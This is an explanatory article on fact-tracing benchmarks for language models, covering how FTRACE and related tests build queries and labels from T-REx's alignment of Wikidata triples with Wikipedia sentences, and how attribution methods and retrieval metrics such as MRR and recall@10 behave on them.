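# Fact-tracing benchmarks built from knowledge-base triples aligned to text

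## What a fact-tracing benchmark consists of

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training examples from which a language model learned a particular fact. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, typically on billions of words from the web, and it learns many facts in the process. Given the words "Carleton College is located in the following country:", a good model continues with "USA". Tracing this fact means finding the training documents that made that continuation likely.

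Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named the task and built the first quantitative benchmark for it, FTRACE, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They were concerned that language models also produce false statements, which are hard for developers to correct without understanding how the models acquire knowledge. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list further uses for linking outputs to training data, including debugging, choosing better training data and paying its rights holders.

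An attribution method scores training examples by their estimated contribution to a model's output. Different benchmarks rank these methods differently. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that BM25, a keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, beats gradient-based methods in some benchmarks and trails them in others. Those benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task all at once, so finding the cause of the disagreement requires looking at how they are built as well as at their results.

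### Queries, pool, labels, metric

A fact-tracing benchmark has four parts: queries, a candidate pool, labelled proponents and a metric.

The queries usually come from a knowledge base, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Carleton College, country, USA). *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses one handwritten sentence template for each of 97 relations to turn triples into text a model can complete. The subject is inserted into the template to make the prompt, the object becomes the answer, and the prompt and answer together form the query.

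The candidate pool is the set of examples that a method must rank for a query. Ideally it would include everything the model trained on, but some methods are too slow for that. The gradient method that Akyürek and colleagues tested took about 15 minutes per query to score a pool of a few hundred examples. Chang and colleagues later ranked 365 million passages.

Labelled proponents are the examples in the pool that the benchmark counts as correct. For the Carleton triple, they would be sentences from which a reader can learn that Carleton College is in the United States. Papers also use "proponent" for any example a method retrieves, correct or not. The metric scores a method by the positions of the labelled proponents in its ranking.

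The labels are the hardest part to produce, because nobody records which documents a model learned a fact from. Each training step shifts the model's weights slightly in response to a batch of text, and the finished weights contain no list of sources. In principle, one could delete a document, retrain the model and check whether it still completes the sentence correctly. For the largest model in Chang and colleagues' study, that would take 365 million training runs, one for each passage. The results could still mislead, because a common fact appears in many documents and the model would learn it from the others if one were deleted.

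Benchmark builders therefore either match triples to the sentences that state them, or invent facts and insert them into the training data so that they control the source. Matching can miss sentences that imply a fact without stating it. For example, Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. The annotations behind their real-world test mostly cover literal statements, so they would usually not label such a sentence.

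### Stating a fact and influencing a prediction

A deeper problem with labels of this kind is that a document can state a fact without influencing the model's prediction, or influence the prediction without stating the fact. A document states a fact if a reader could learn the fact from it, and it influences a prediction if training on it changed the probability that the model assigns to the answer.

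A sentence that states a fact can have almost no influence on a model's answer when the model already gives the right answer with near certainty. Passages that don't state the fact also often influence the answer. Chang and colleagues asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, and the passage their method ranked first said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess but doesn't entail it. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and Chang and colleagues suggest that in cases like this it guesses from associations between names and nationalities.

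Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and, for each fact it had learned from the text, took the ten sentences that a gradient method ranked as most influential. Only 19% of those sentences named both entities of the fact, while another 66% named just one, such as Paris without France. Their explanation is that sentences with one entity are far more common, and that a model can learn from them which answers are likely in general. This is plausible, but the 66% is an estimate from the kind of method being evaluated, so some of it may be error.

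For more direct evidence, Chang and colleagues gave their finished model one extra training step on a single sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.90 for sentences chosen by TrackStar, their gradient method.

Instead of measuring the effect of one extra training step, a researcher could define an example's influence as the effect of removing it and retraining, or of giving it slightly more weight and letting the model settle into a new optimum. These definitions give different results. In the experiments of *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), exact removal and finite reweighting produced diverging rankings, and the settled response to a tiny reweighting was almost uncorrelated with the response to a single training step.

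The labels mark documents that state a fact, whereas gradient methods estimate influence. A low score may therefore mean that the method is bad at finding influential examples, or that it finds them but they don't state the fact. Documents that state a claim are the ones needed to check whether it has support, but working out why a model produces the claim requires the documents that influenced it.

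### BM25, hidden representations and gradients

Most comparisons include methods based on word overlap, similarity of hidden representations, and gradients. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for attribution, classes only the gradient-based methods as attribution methods and treats the others as baselines.

**BM25** scores a training example $z$ by the words it shares with the query $q$. A shared word counts for more if it is rare in the corpus, and for more if it occurs several times in the example, with diminishing returns; long examples get a discount, since they contain more words of every kind. Akyürek and colleagues use this version:

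$$\text{BM25}(z,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\!\left(\frac{N+1}{N_t}\right)\left(\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L(z)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(z,t)}+1\right)$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, $N_t$ the number that contain the word $t$, $f(z,t)$ the count of $t$ in $z$, $L(z)$ the length of $z$ and $L_{\text{avg}}$ the average length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ set how fast repetition stops paying and how heavy the length discount is. In a corpus of a million examples, a word found in ten of them gets a weight of about 11.5, against 0.7 for a word found in half. With $k_1=1.5$ and an example of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two and 2.17 for ten. (The final +1 comes from a variant called BM25+. Since the sum as printed runs over every word of the query, it adds the same amount to every example and leaves the ranking alone.)

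BM25 matches names well, and names are most of what identifies a fact. It doesn't match different wordings of the same thing, so a sentence placing Carleton College in the "United States" gets no credit for the answer "USA". It also returns the same ranking for every model, including one that never learned the fact.

**Representation similarity** does use the model. As a network processes a text, each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, the hidden representation. Akyürek and colleagues average these over the tokens to get one vector $h$ per text, then take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

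$$\text{sim}(z,q)=\frac{h(z)\cdot h(q)}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert h(q)\rVert}$$

This method measures how similarly the model represents two texts, so in principle it can match paraphrases that share no words. But its formula doesn't account for how training on one text would change the model's prediction of the other. In the FTRACE experiments, the first layer, which looks up a vector for each token, worked best, and the authors conclude from this that much of the method's success comes from lexical similarity.

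**Gradient methods** start from training itself. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts the text $z$, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. A training step on $z$ moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ times the gradient the other way. To a first approximation, the loss on the query then falls by

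$$L(q,\theta)-L\big(q,\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\big)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

TracIn, the gradient method that Akyürek and colleagues tested, uses this dot product, without the constant $\eta$, as its score. If training on $z$ moves the weights in a direction that also helps with $q$, the score is positive. The full method sums the product over every step taken on $z$, but Akyürek and colleagues approximated the sum with three copies of the model saved at different points in training.

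The raw dot product has a flaw that a small example shows. Let the query's gradient be $(1, 0)$. A long, mostly irrelevant document has gradient $(3, 9)$ and a short relevant one has $(2, 0.5)$. The dot products are 3 and 2, so the irrelevant document wins through sheer size. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients removes the advantage:

$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{norm}}(z,q)=\sum_{k}\frac{\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_k)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_k)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_k)\rVert}$$

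where $k$ runs over the saved copies. The scores for one copy become 0.32 and 0.97, and the order flips. In one comparison by Chang and colleagues, this change alone raised a gradient method's mean reciprocal rank, a retrieval score defined below, from 0.064 to 0.266. Normalisation has a cost of its own. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences for their facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as a dateline giving a city and a day, and they blame the normalisation, which lets a single mention of a name dominate a very short text.

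Gradients also shrink when the model is confident, a state researchers call saturation. The usual training loss for a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, and Yu and colleagues show that its gradient contains the factor $1-p$. This factor is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p=0.99$. A sentence may therefore state exactly the right fact and still get a tiny raw score because the model already predicts it well when the gradient is computed.

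One FTRACE query is about the employer of the journalist Mishal Husain, which was the BBC when the paper appeared in 2022. All three methods give the top rank to a sentence about a BBC spelling show on which she read out the words, but their next results differ. BM25 returns the same sentence with a different word masked, then a sentence about another presenter who "now works for the BBC". The method based on hidden representations returns a sentence about a BBC sitcom. TracIn returns sentences about a physicist and a Malaysian man, both named Husain.

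### Three ways to score a ranked list

Suppose a method has ranked the pool for the Carleton query, and the four labelled proponents sit at ranks 2, 5, 9 and 14. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the first labelled proponent, here 1/2. Recall@10 is the share of the labelled proponents found in the top ten, here three of four. Hit rate@10 asks only for at least one labelled proponent in the top ten, so this query counts as a hit. A benchmark averages each quantity over its queries, and the average of the reciprocal ranks is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. Adding a second made-up query on which the method does badly gives:

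| Query | Ranks of labelled proponents | Reciprocal rank | Recall@10 | Hit rate@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleton College, country | 2, 5, 9, 14 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ricky Gervais, occupation | 12, 30 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.29 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

Unlike the other two metrics, Recall@10 cannot reach 1 when a fact has more than ten labelled proponents. If a fact has 50, even a perfect ranking scores 0.2, because only ten of them fit in the top ten.

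Two of the main papers in this field use the name "recall@10" for different measures. Chang and colleagues define it as the proportion of facts with a supporting example in the top ten, which is a hit rate. The FTRACE figures must be something else, because on that paper's synthetic test, built from invented facts, TracIn has an MRR of 100 (on a scale to 100) but a recall@10 of 8.02. An MRR of 100 means that a labelled proponent came first for every query, so the hit rate would also be 100.

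The paper's precision@10, the share of the top ten that are labelled proponents, settles what the 8.02 is. It stands at 99.5, so about 9.95 of every ten retrieved examples were correct, and 9.95 is 8.02% of 124. That is a share of the labelled proponents. (The paper gives 62 proponents per fact, exactly half of 124; the difference may come from how the authors counted masked versions of one sentence.)

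When a table reports both MRR and recall@10, the MRR can be used to check whether recall@10 could be a hit rate, meaning the share of queries with at least one labelled proponent in the top ten. A query's reciprocal rank is at most 1 if a labelled proponent appears in the top ten and at most 1/11 otherwise. On the real facts in FTRACE, BM25 has an MRR of 77.55%, which requires a hit rate of at least 75%. Its reported recall@10 is 60.89%, so that figure cannot be a hit rate.

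The mix-up is easy to make when comparing the papers. BM25's "recall@10" appears to improve from 60.89 in FTRACE to 77.3 in Chang and colleagues' test on Wikipedia sentences, but its MRR falls from 77.55 to 59.2. Yu and colleagues avoid the ceiling by measuring recall@N, where N is the query's number of labelled proponents, so a perfect ranking always scores 1.

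## Aligning Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences

Akyürek and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both took their real-world labels from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia sentences to triples from Wikidata, a knowledge base that volunteers edit. People could do this matching by hand, but it is slow. Google-RE, an earlier dataset that annotators aligned manually, has 60,000 sentences and covers five relations.

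Distant supervision replaces the annotators with the assumption that any sentence mentioning both the subject and the object of a knowledge-base triple states that triple. A program can then label millions of sentences by looking up pairs of names.

A sentence that mentions both entities in a triple often doesn't state the relation between them. *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis et al., 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives the example "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland". A program that looks up Dublin and Ireland will find the triple for Dublin being the capital of Ireland, but the sentence doesn't state that fact. A sentence can also state a fact and get no label, because it refers to the subject as "he", because the software doesn't recognise a name, or because the knowledge base lacks the triple.

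*DocRED* (2019), a dataset of relations between entities anywhere in a document, gives a rough idea of how many wrong labels to expect. A program proposed relations by linking names to Wikidata, and annotators kept 57.2% of them after review. Sentence-level matching should do better, because two names in the same sentence are more likely to be related in the way the triple describes than two names several sentences apart.

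### The T-REx pipeline

Elsahar and colleagues started with 4.6 million English documents from DBpedia Abstracts, a corpus of the introductory sections of Wikipedia articles, and 144 million triples from a Wikidata export of May 2017. Their software processes each document in stages:

1. **Splitting.** A tokenizer marks where each sentence and each word begins and ends.
2. **Entity linking.** DBpedia Spotlight, a program that finds names in text, connects each name to its entry in the knowledge base.
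3. **Dates.** SUTime, a tool from Stanford, finds expressions of time and converts them to a standard format, so that "7 January 1984" and "January 7, 1984" match the same value.
4. **Relation matching.** The software searches the text for the label of each relation or one of its aliases. The words "bordered by", for example, match the relation "shares border with".
5. **Coreference.** Stanford's CoreNLP software and a heuristic work out what the pronouns refer to. The heuristic uses properties such as gender to decide which pronouns can stand for an entity, then links matching pronouns to the main entity of the document, which is the subject of the article.
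6. **Alignment.** One of three rules decides which triples to attach to which sentences.

Errors at an early stage carry through to the end. If the linker misses a name, for instance, no rule can match it to a triple. The choice of Wikidata export also affects which triples are available. The readme of the T-REx code describes an export from August 2016 that leaves out every statement with a qualifier (for example, the dates a player spent at a club). The paper names the 2017 export, so it isn't clear whether this omission affects the published data.

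### Three alignment rules

Take a triple $(x, y, z)$ with subject $x$, relation $y$ and object $z$. Let $E_i$ be the set of entities that the linker found by name in sentence $i$, $C_i$ the entities that the sentence mentions through pronouns, $P_i$ the relations whose wording appears in it, and $d$ the main entity of the document. The rules attach the triple to the sentence under these conditions:

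$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AllEnt:}&\quad x\in E_i\cup C_i \ \text{ and }\ z\in E_i\cup C_i\\
\text{SPO:}&\quad x\in E_i,\ \ z\in E_i\ \text{ and }\ y\in P_i\\
\text{NoSub:}&\quad (x=d\ \text{ and }\ z\in E_i)\ \text{ or }\ (z=d\ \text{ and }\ x\in E_i)
\end{aligned}$$

AllEnt is distant supervision that also counts pronouns as mentions of entities. SPO further requires the sentence to contain words for the relation. NoSub requires only one of the two entities to appear in the sentence and treats the sentence as being about the article's subject. It does this because a Wikipedia abstract usually names its subject once, at the beginning, and then uses pronouns or leaves the subject implicit.

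Elsahar and colleagues compare the rules on a short text about David Bowie. Its second sentence says he was born in Brixton, London, and names his parents. From this sentence, AllEnt produces triples stating that his mother died in London and that his parents divorced, neither of which the text mentions. NoSub can't produce these triples because every triple it attaches must include Bowie. SPO doesn't produce them because the sentence contains no words for dying or divorcing.

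| Rule | Aligned triples | Abstracts covered | Relations | Accuracy | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllEnt | 11.1M | 3.09M | 633 | 88.0% | 0.854 |
| SPO | 1.2M | 0.79M | 336 | 95.7% | 0.926 |
| NoSub | 5.2M | 2.85M | 642 | 97.8% | 0.962 |

The figures usually quoted for T-REx come from two different alignment methods. AllEnt produced the 11 million triples aligned with 3.09 million abstracts, while the 97.8% accuracy is for NoSub, which produced fewer than half as many triples. At AllEnt's accuracy, about 1.3 million of its 11.1 million alignments would be wrong.

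### How the accuracy was measured

The accuracy figures come from crowd workers, who judged 2,600 aligned triples from 700 abstracts. The paper doesn't report how many triples came from each rule. If the split was even, each rule had about 870, which gives a margin of error of roughly two percentage points for AllEnt and one for NoSub. Workers read each document and marked a triple as true only if the document explicitly mentioned it. One question in four was a test with a known answer, and Elsahar and colleagues disqualified anyone who scored below 80% on the test questions.

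The workers saw only triples that a rule had already attached to a sentence, so their judgements measure precision, the share of attached triples that are correct. They don't measure label recall, the share of sentences stating a fact that carry its label, so a pipeline that labelled one sentence correctly and missed all the others would score 100%.

Precision also varies by relation. With AllEnt, the workers accepted every triple they saw for "member of sports team", but only 40% for "capital" and 14% for "shares border with". Countries and cities appear together in sentences for many reasons, whereas a footballer and a club usually appear together because he played for it. With SPO, the workers accepted all the "capital" and "shares border with" triples.

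Workers sometimes accepted doubtful triples, as shown by the file of votes that Hady Elsahar published (hadyelsahar, 2018). NoSub attached a triple giving Como as the place where the architect Giuseppe Terragni died, and three of five workers accepted it, although the text mentions Como only as the site of one of his buildings. All five accepted a triple about the citizenship of "Dean", the middle name of the motorcycle racer Ronnie Dean Correy. The paper reports at least five judgements per triple, but some entries in the file have only two. These cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the real precision is somewhat lower than the published figure.

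### What a record contains

Elsahar (2017), in *T-Rex*, released a sample of 10,000 documents, but the vote file is easier to learn from because it lists the triples that each rule attached. One entry is about the actor Max Riemelt and has two sentences. The first gives his date of birth and his birthplace, East Berlin in East Germany, and describes him as a German actor. The second mentions his role in the television series *Sense8*, using "He" instead of his name. AllEnt attached eight triples:

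| Triple | Does the text support it? | Workers who accepted it, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (Max Riemelt, occupation, actor) | Yes | 5 |
| (Max Riemelt, date of birth, 7 January 1984) | Yes | 5 |
| (Sense8, cast member, Max Riemelt) | Yes, through "He" | 5 |
| (East Berlin, country, East Germany) | By implication | 5 |
| (East Berlin, located in, East Germany) | By implication | 5 |
| (East Germany, contains, East Berlin) | By implication | 5 |
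| (East Berlin, capital of, East Germany) | No | 3 |
| (East Germany, capital, East Berlin) | No | 3 |

The two "capital" triples are true, but the text doesn't mention them. They still count as correct in the accuracy figure, since a majority accepted them.

Riemelt's birthplace is missing from the list, even though the text states it. The linker found both Riemelt and East Berlin, so AllEnt would have attached the triple if Wikidata had contained it. Wikidata probably either had no birthplace for him at the time or listed Berlin instead of East Berlin. If it listed Berlin, a tracing method that retrieved this sentence for the query about his birthplace would get no credit. His German citizenship is also missing.

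An entry about Scott Allen Fry, an American vice admiral, shows a different cause. Its one sentence gives his birthplace and career, but AllEnt attached three triples that only place a town, a military staff and a fleet in the United States. None is about Fry, so the linker probably didn't recognise him.

The T-REx dataset's web page, *A Large Scale Alignment of Natural Language with Knowledge Base Triples*, illustrates its format with part of a record for Andorra, which also shows how a label can end up on the wrong sentence. NoSub attached the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan) to the opening sentence, which contains "Catalan" only because it gives the country's name in that language. The sentence that states the official language comes five sentences later. AllEnt and SPO can't label it because it doesn't name Andorra or use a pronoun for it. NoSub can label it if the linker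 recognises "Catalan" there too.

The crowd test wouldn't detect this error, because workers judged whether the document mentions the triple, and a worker who read to the end would correctly answer yes. In fact tracing, though, the label applies to the sentence. A method that ranked the opening sentence first for Andorra's official language would be scored as correct, even though that sentence doesn't state the fact.

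SPO attached the triple (Andorra, shares border with, Spain) to the same opening sentence, this time correctly, because the sentence contains "Andorra", "bordered by" and "Spain". By the same logic it would attach (Spain, shares border with, France), since the sentence describes Andorra as lying between the two. That triple is true, but a reader couldn't learn it from the sentence.

The record also contains a splitting error. Its second sentence ends at the full stop in "A.D.", which cuts off the year of Andorra's founding charter, 988, from the words about the charter. (The text ends with Andorra "entering service" in 1970, which makes no sense for a country. It may have been added to show how the format handles dates.)

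### Why some papers count 19.6 million sentences

Elsahar and colleagues report 6.2 million sentences, but Chang and colleagues search 19.6 million sentences from the same dataset. Neither paper explains the difference. The smaller number probably includes only sentences with at least one triple attached, while the larger one includes every sentence in the source documents.

The arithmetic supports this. *Encoding Knowledge Graph Entity Aliases in Attentive Neural Network* (2019), an entity-linking paper that used T-REx, describes it as 4.65 million documents with 6.2 million sentences. That would be 1.3 sentences per document, too few for text like the Andorra abstract, which has more than ten. A total of 19.6 million sentences gives 4.2 per document, a much more plausible length for a Wikipedia introduction.

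If this is right, about 13.4 million of the 19.6 million sentences have no triple attached. When a tracing method searches the full set, each of these sentences counts as a wrong answer to every query, even if it states the fact being traced. Tracing studies therefore need a separate step to find the sentences that the alignment missed.

### LAMA and KILT

Tracing papers mostly don't take their queries from T-REx directly. They use two smaller datasets that other researchers derived from it for different purposes.

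Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built LAMA to measure factual knowledge in language models. They chose 41 Wikidata relations, took at most 1,000 facts for each, and wrote one template per relation by hand to turn each triple into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as "Adolphe Adam died in ___". The T-REx part of LAMA has 34,039 facts and includes both relations with one right answer and relations with several.

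LAMA's strictest filter keeps a fact only if its object is a single token, and the models choose from a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. The stated reason is that predicting several tokens would require extra settings that obscure what LAMA is meant to measure. Riemelt's triple with the answer "actor" could pass this filter, but his date of birth and any triple with the answer "East Berlin" could not. LAMA also tests only the prediction of objects, not subjects or relations.

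A model may answer wrongly because of the template's wording, even when it has the fact. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) noticed that the template for religion calls for an adjective, as in "the Christian religion", while the expected answers are nouns such as "Christianity". When they put ten solved examples of the same relation before each question, the share of T-REx facts that BERT-large got right rose from 32.5% to 44.8%.

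*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of tasks that require looking things up in Wikipedia. One of them is a slot-filling version of T-REx, in which a system receives a subject and a relation and must supply the object. Each question has a list of acceptable answers, each with the passage that supports it. This version of T-REx has 2.3 million instances, according to *KGI* (2022), a system built for these tasks. The dataset also lists alternative names for entities, so "USA" and "United States" can both be right, and it allows answers of several words.

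To give all its tasks the same source text, KILT mapped their supporting passages to a Wikipedia snapshot from 1 August 2019. For each passage, a program found the matching page and then the span of text on that page with the highest BLEU score, a measure of word overlap. KILT removed answers from the development and test sets if their passages scored below 0.5, which discarded an average of 18% of the data across the tasks, excluding entity linking. It kept everything in the training sets.

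This filter removes passages that changed too much between versions of Wikipedia, but it doesn't check whether the original passage stated the fact. Human annotators added supporting passages for two of KILT's question-answering datasets, but not for T-REx, and KILT warns that other pages may also contain the answer.

KILT scores a system on whether it finds the right page, which is too coarse for tracing a fact to a sentence. Chang and colleagues therefore merged KILT back into the original T-REx to recover the labelled sentences. After they dropped ambiguous prompts, 1.2 million facts remained, with an average of 2.5 labelled sentences each. Some linking errors also remained, such as a query about which country "City" is located in, with Finland as the expected answer.

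### Newer aligned corpora

Newer corpora have addressed some of T-REx's weaknesses. *WebIE* (2023) uses sentences from the wider web instead of Wikipedia. It aligns triples by distant supervision, then filters them with an entailment model that predicts whether the sentence supports the triple. For a subset of the remaining triples, three crowd workers each judged whether a reader could infer the relation from the sentence itself, so this subset should avoid the problem with Andorra's official language.

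In *FactNet*, the largest alignment, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) link 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to 3.01 billion pieces of evidence from Wikipedia in 316 languages, using snapshots from November 2025. The evidence can be a sentence, a table cell or a field in an infobox, the summary panel beside an article. The researchers present exact text positions as an advantage over T-REx, which they describe as aligned only at the sentence level, although the Andorra record in T-REx gives character positions for the entities.

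In FactNet, Shen and colleagues checked 4,200 items and found a precision of 92.1%, close to the T-REx figures. They also estimated that the alignment method fails to find evidence for 24% of facts, with a range of 20% to 28%. The rate is 17% in the languages with the most resources and 36% in those with the fewest. In a sample of 300 missed facts, paraphrase caused 45% of the misses, gaps in the mapping of infobox templates caused 28%, and missing entity links caused 18%.

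These numbers don't transfer directly to T-REx, which has different rules and no infoboxes. FactNet also searches for evidence only on the subject's own page, so it would miss a sentence about Riemelt's birthplace in an article on East Berlin. For tracing, that sentence matters as much as one on his own page, because the model trained on both.

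## Turning aligned sentences into a tracing test

T-REx shows which sentences state a fact, but a model may have learned that fact from other text. To address this, Akyürek and colleagues looked for facts that a pretrained model didn't know, trained it further on T-REx sentences stating those facts, and checked whether it had learned them. If it had, those sentences were the likely source. They used this method, which they call "novel fact injection", to build FTRACE-TREx, the half of FTRACE that tests real facts.

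### Masking sentences and matching triples

Akyürek and colleagues used mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters. In pretraining, it learned to fill in stretches of text that had been removed and replaced with markers. They turned the T-REx sentences into exercises of the same kind. For each triple attached to a sentence, they made one example with the subject missing and one with the object missing. From the sentence about the BBC spelling show, for instance, they made one example in which the model must supply "BBC" and another in which it must supply "Mishal Husain". They then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on all these examples for 60,000 steps.

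The queries come from LAMA, whose templates express triples that also appear in T-REx. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"* gives the example "Paul Ehrlich used to work in ___", with the answer Frankfurt. Each query record holds the Wikidata identifiers of its subject, relation and object, and each training example lists the identifiers of the triples it expresses. A query's labelled proponents are all the training examples that express its triple.

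Nobody rereads the sentences at this stage, so any error in T-REx's alignment becomes an error in the labels. The training example on the dataset card contains such an error. Its sentence explains that the name "Austroasiatic" comes from the Latin words for "south" and "Asia", hence "South Asia", and the model must fill in the last two words. The attached triples, decoded from their identifiers, are (South Asia, part of, Asia) and (South Asia, continent, Asia). Both are true, but neither is in the sentence. If a query asked for South Asia's continent, a method would get credit for retrieving this sentence.

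The labels also ignore which entity is missing. A query asks for the object given the subject, as in the Ehrlich example. A training example with the subject missing trains the model in the opposite direction, to produce "Paul Ehrlich" from "Frankfurt", yet it counts as a proponent all the same. (Akyürek and colleagues write that they masked either entity in the queries too. But the released set has exactly one query for each fact, and LAMA chose its facts so that the object would be a single token, so the queries probably always hide the object.)

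### Scoring by sentence

Many sentences carry several triples and therefore enter the training set in several masked versions. A version that hides some other name in the spelling-show sentence still contains the words about Husain and the BBC, so it is unclear whether it should count as a proponent for the query about her employer. Akyürek and colleagues avoided the question by asking only whether a method finds the right sentence. If $M(s)$ is the set of masked versions of sentence $s$, the sentence's score for query $q$ is the highest score of any version:

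$$\text{score}(s,q)=\max_{m\in M(s)}\text{score}(m,q)$$

If a method ranks three versions of a wrong sentence first and a version of the right sentence fourth, the reciprocal rank is 1/4 when counted by example, but 1/2 when counted by sentence, because the right sentence is then second. Counting by sentence also prevents a method from filling its top ten with copies of one sentence, as BM25 began to do for the Husain query.

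Taking the maximum score over a sentence's versions affects some methods more than others. BM25 scores the words of the input and answer together, so hiding a different name barely changes the result. A gradient method computes the loss only on the missing words, so its score can depend heavily on which name is missing. A sentence with many versions then has more chances of a high score, whether or not it states the fact.

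### Saturation and the novelty filter

Saturation makes the test unreliable if the model could already answer a query before fine-tuning. The loss on that query starts near zero, so fine-tuning can barely lower it, and TracIn's ranking is of very little use. The labels are also wrong, because the model learned the fact during pretraining, from documents outside the benchmark.

Akyürek and colleagues therefore tested only on queries that met two conditions:

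1. Before fine-tuning, the right answer was not among the model's top three predictions.
2. After fine-tuning, the right answer was its first prediction.

The predictions come from beam search, which builds several candidate answers token by token and keeps the most probable ones. mT5 had the right answer in its top three for 24.3% of the queries before fine-tuning and 47.4% afterwards. The filter therefore removes about a quarter of the queries because the model could already answer them, and more than half because it still couldn't answer them after fine-tuning. Some queries may belong to both groups.

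The filter deals with saturation at the start of fine-tuning, but the problem returns once the model has learned the fact. In experiments by Yu and colleagues with invented facts, the factor $1-p$, which scales each token's gradient, averaged below 0.01 for the documents from which the model had learned those facts. Normalising the gradient only partly helps, because dividing the whole gradient by its length doesn't change the relative weights of the tokens. If a two-token target consists of an answer predicted with probability 0.99 and an uninformative word predicted with probability 0.9, the factors are 0.01 and 0.1, so the uninformative word gets ten times the weight even after normalisation.

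Yu and colleagues attack the problem by changing the loss instead of the queries. They replace the usual loss $-\log p$ with the negative log-odds, whose gradient lacks the troublesome factor:

$$L_{\text{nlo}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{nlo}}=\frac{\nabla_\theta(-\log p)}{1-p}$$

At $p=0.99$ this multiplies the token's gradient by 100. Researchers use the new loss only to compute attribution scores, not to train the model.

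### Why the guarantee is weak for mT5

mT5 had probably already seen most of the benchmark's sentences, or other versions of them, before fine-tuning, so "novel" is too strong a word for the facts that pass the filter. Akyürek and colleagues note that mT5's pretraining corpus, mC4, includes all of Wikipedia. T-REx takes its sentences from Wikipedia introductions.

A failure before fine-tuning can therefore mean that the model had not learned the fact, or that it ranked the right answer fourth. Akyürek and colleagues ask whether a model that makes an assertion with 10% probability should count as knowing it, and they concede that the right answer may have been "close to the surface". The model may also have misread the template, a problem that Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann eased for BERT-large by putting solved examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more than a million gap-filling exercises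 could similarly bring out facts that mT5 had learned much earlier in training. In that case, an exercise about a different person's workplace could affect the answer to the Ehrlich query as much as a sentence about Ehrlich.

Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure with mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, and their results show how much the set of "learned" facts depends on the run. They used a looser filter, in which the first prediction must be wrong before fine-tuning and right after it. Accuracy on the 31,479 queries rose from 10.7% to 33.7%, or from about 3,370 right answers to 10,610, and 8,437 queries passed the filter. If those 8,437 right answers are new, about 2,170 queries were answered correctly both times, so roughly 1,200 answers went from right to wrong. The model lost over a third of the facts it could produce before fine-tuning, even though the training data contained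 labelled sentences for them.

They then drew 50 of the new facts that the model already answered correctly halfway through fine-tuning, and retrained the model on the same data with eight other random seeds. The retrained models answered 86% of these facts correctly on average, ranging from 80% to 92% across runs. Whether the model learns a fact therefore depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training examples, and the model would probably miss more of the facts that weren't selected for stability.

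### What the first comparison found

Akyürek and colleagues randomly drew 200 queries from those that passed their filter, scored the methods, and repeated this three times. TracIn can use copies of the model saved during pretraining or fine-tuning, and the method based on hidden representations can use either model, so the table has two versions of each. They also added the two methods' scores. As a floor, they included a baseline that gives 1 to every training example with the same answer as the query. All figures are percentages.

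| Method | MRR, fine-tuned | MRR, pretrained | Recall@10, fine-tuned | Recall@10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 14.5 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| TracIn | 48.6 | 62.4 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Hidden representations | 64.3 | 60.6 | 57.9 | 54.9 |
| TracIn + hidden representations | 58.5 | 67.7 | 61.7 | 61.6 |

BM25 beats the combination by ten points in MRR, and beats either method alone by more, but the combination matches it in recall@10. The comparison favours the other methods, because the researchers tuned them extensively and reported the best settings but left BM25 at its defaults. The other methods also ranked only a few hundred candidates per query, so their scores are upper limits.

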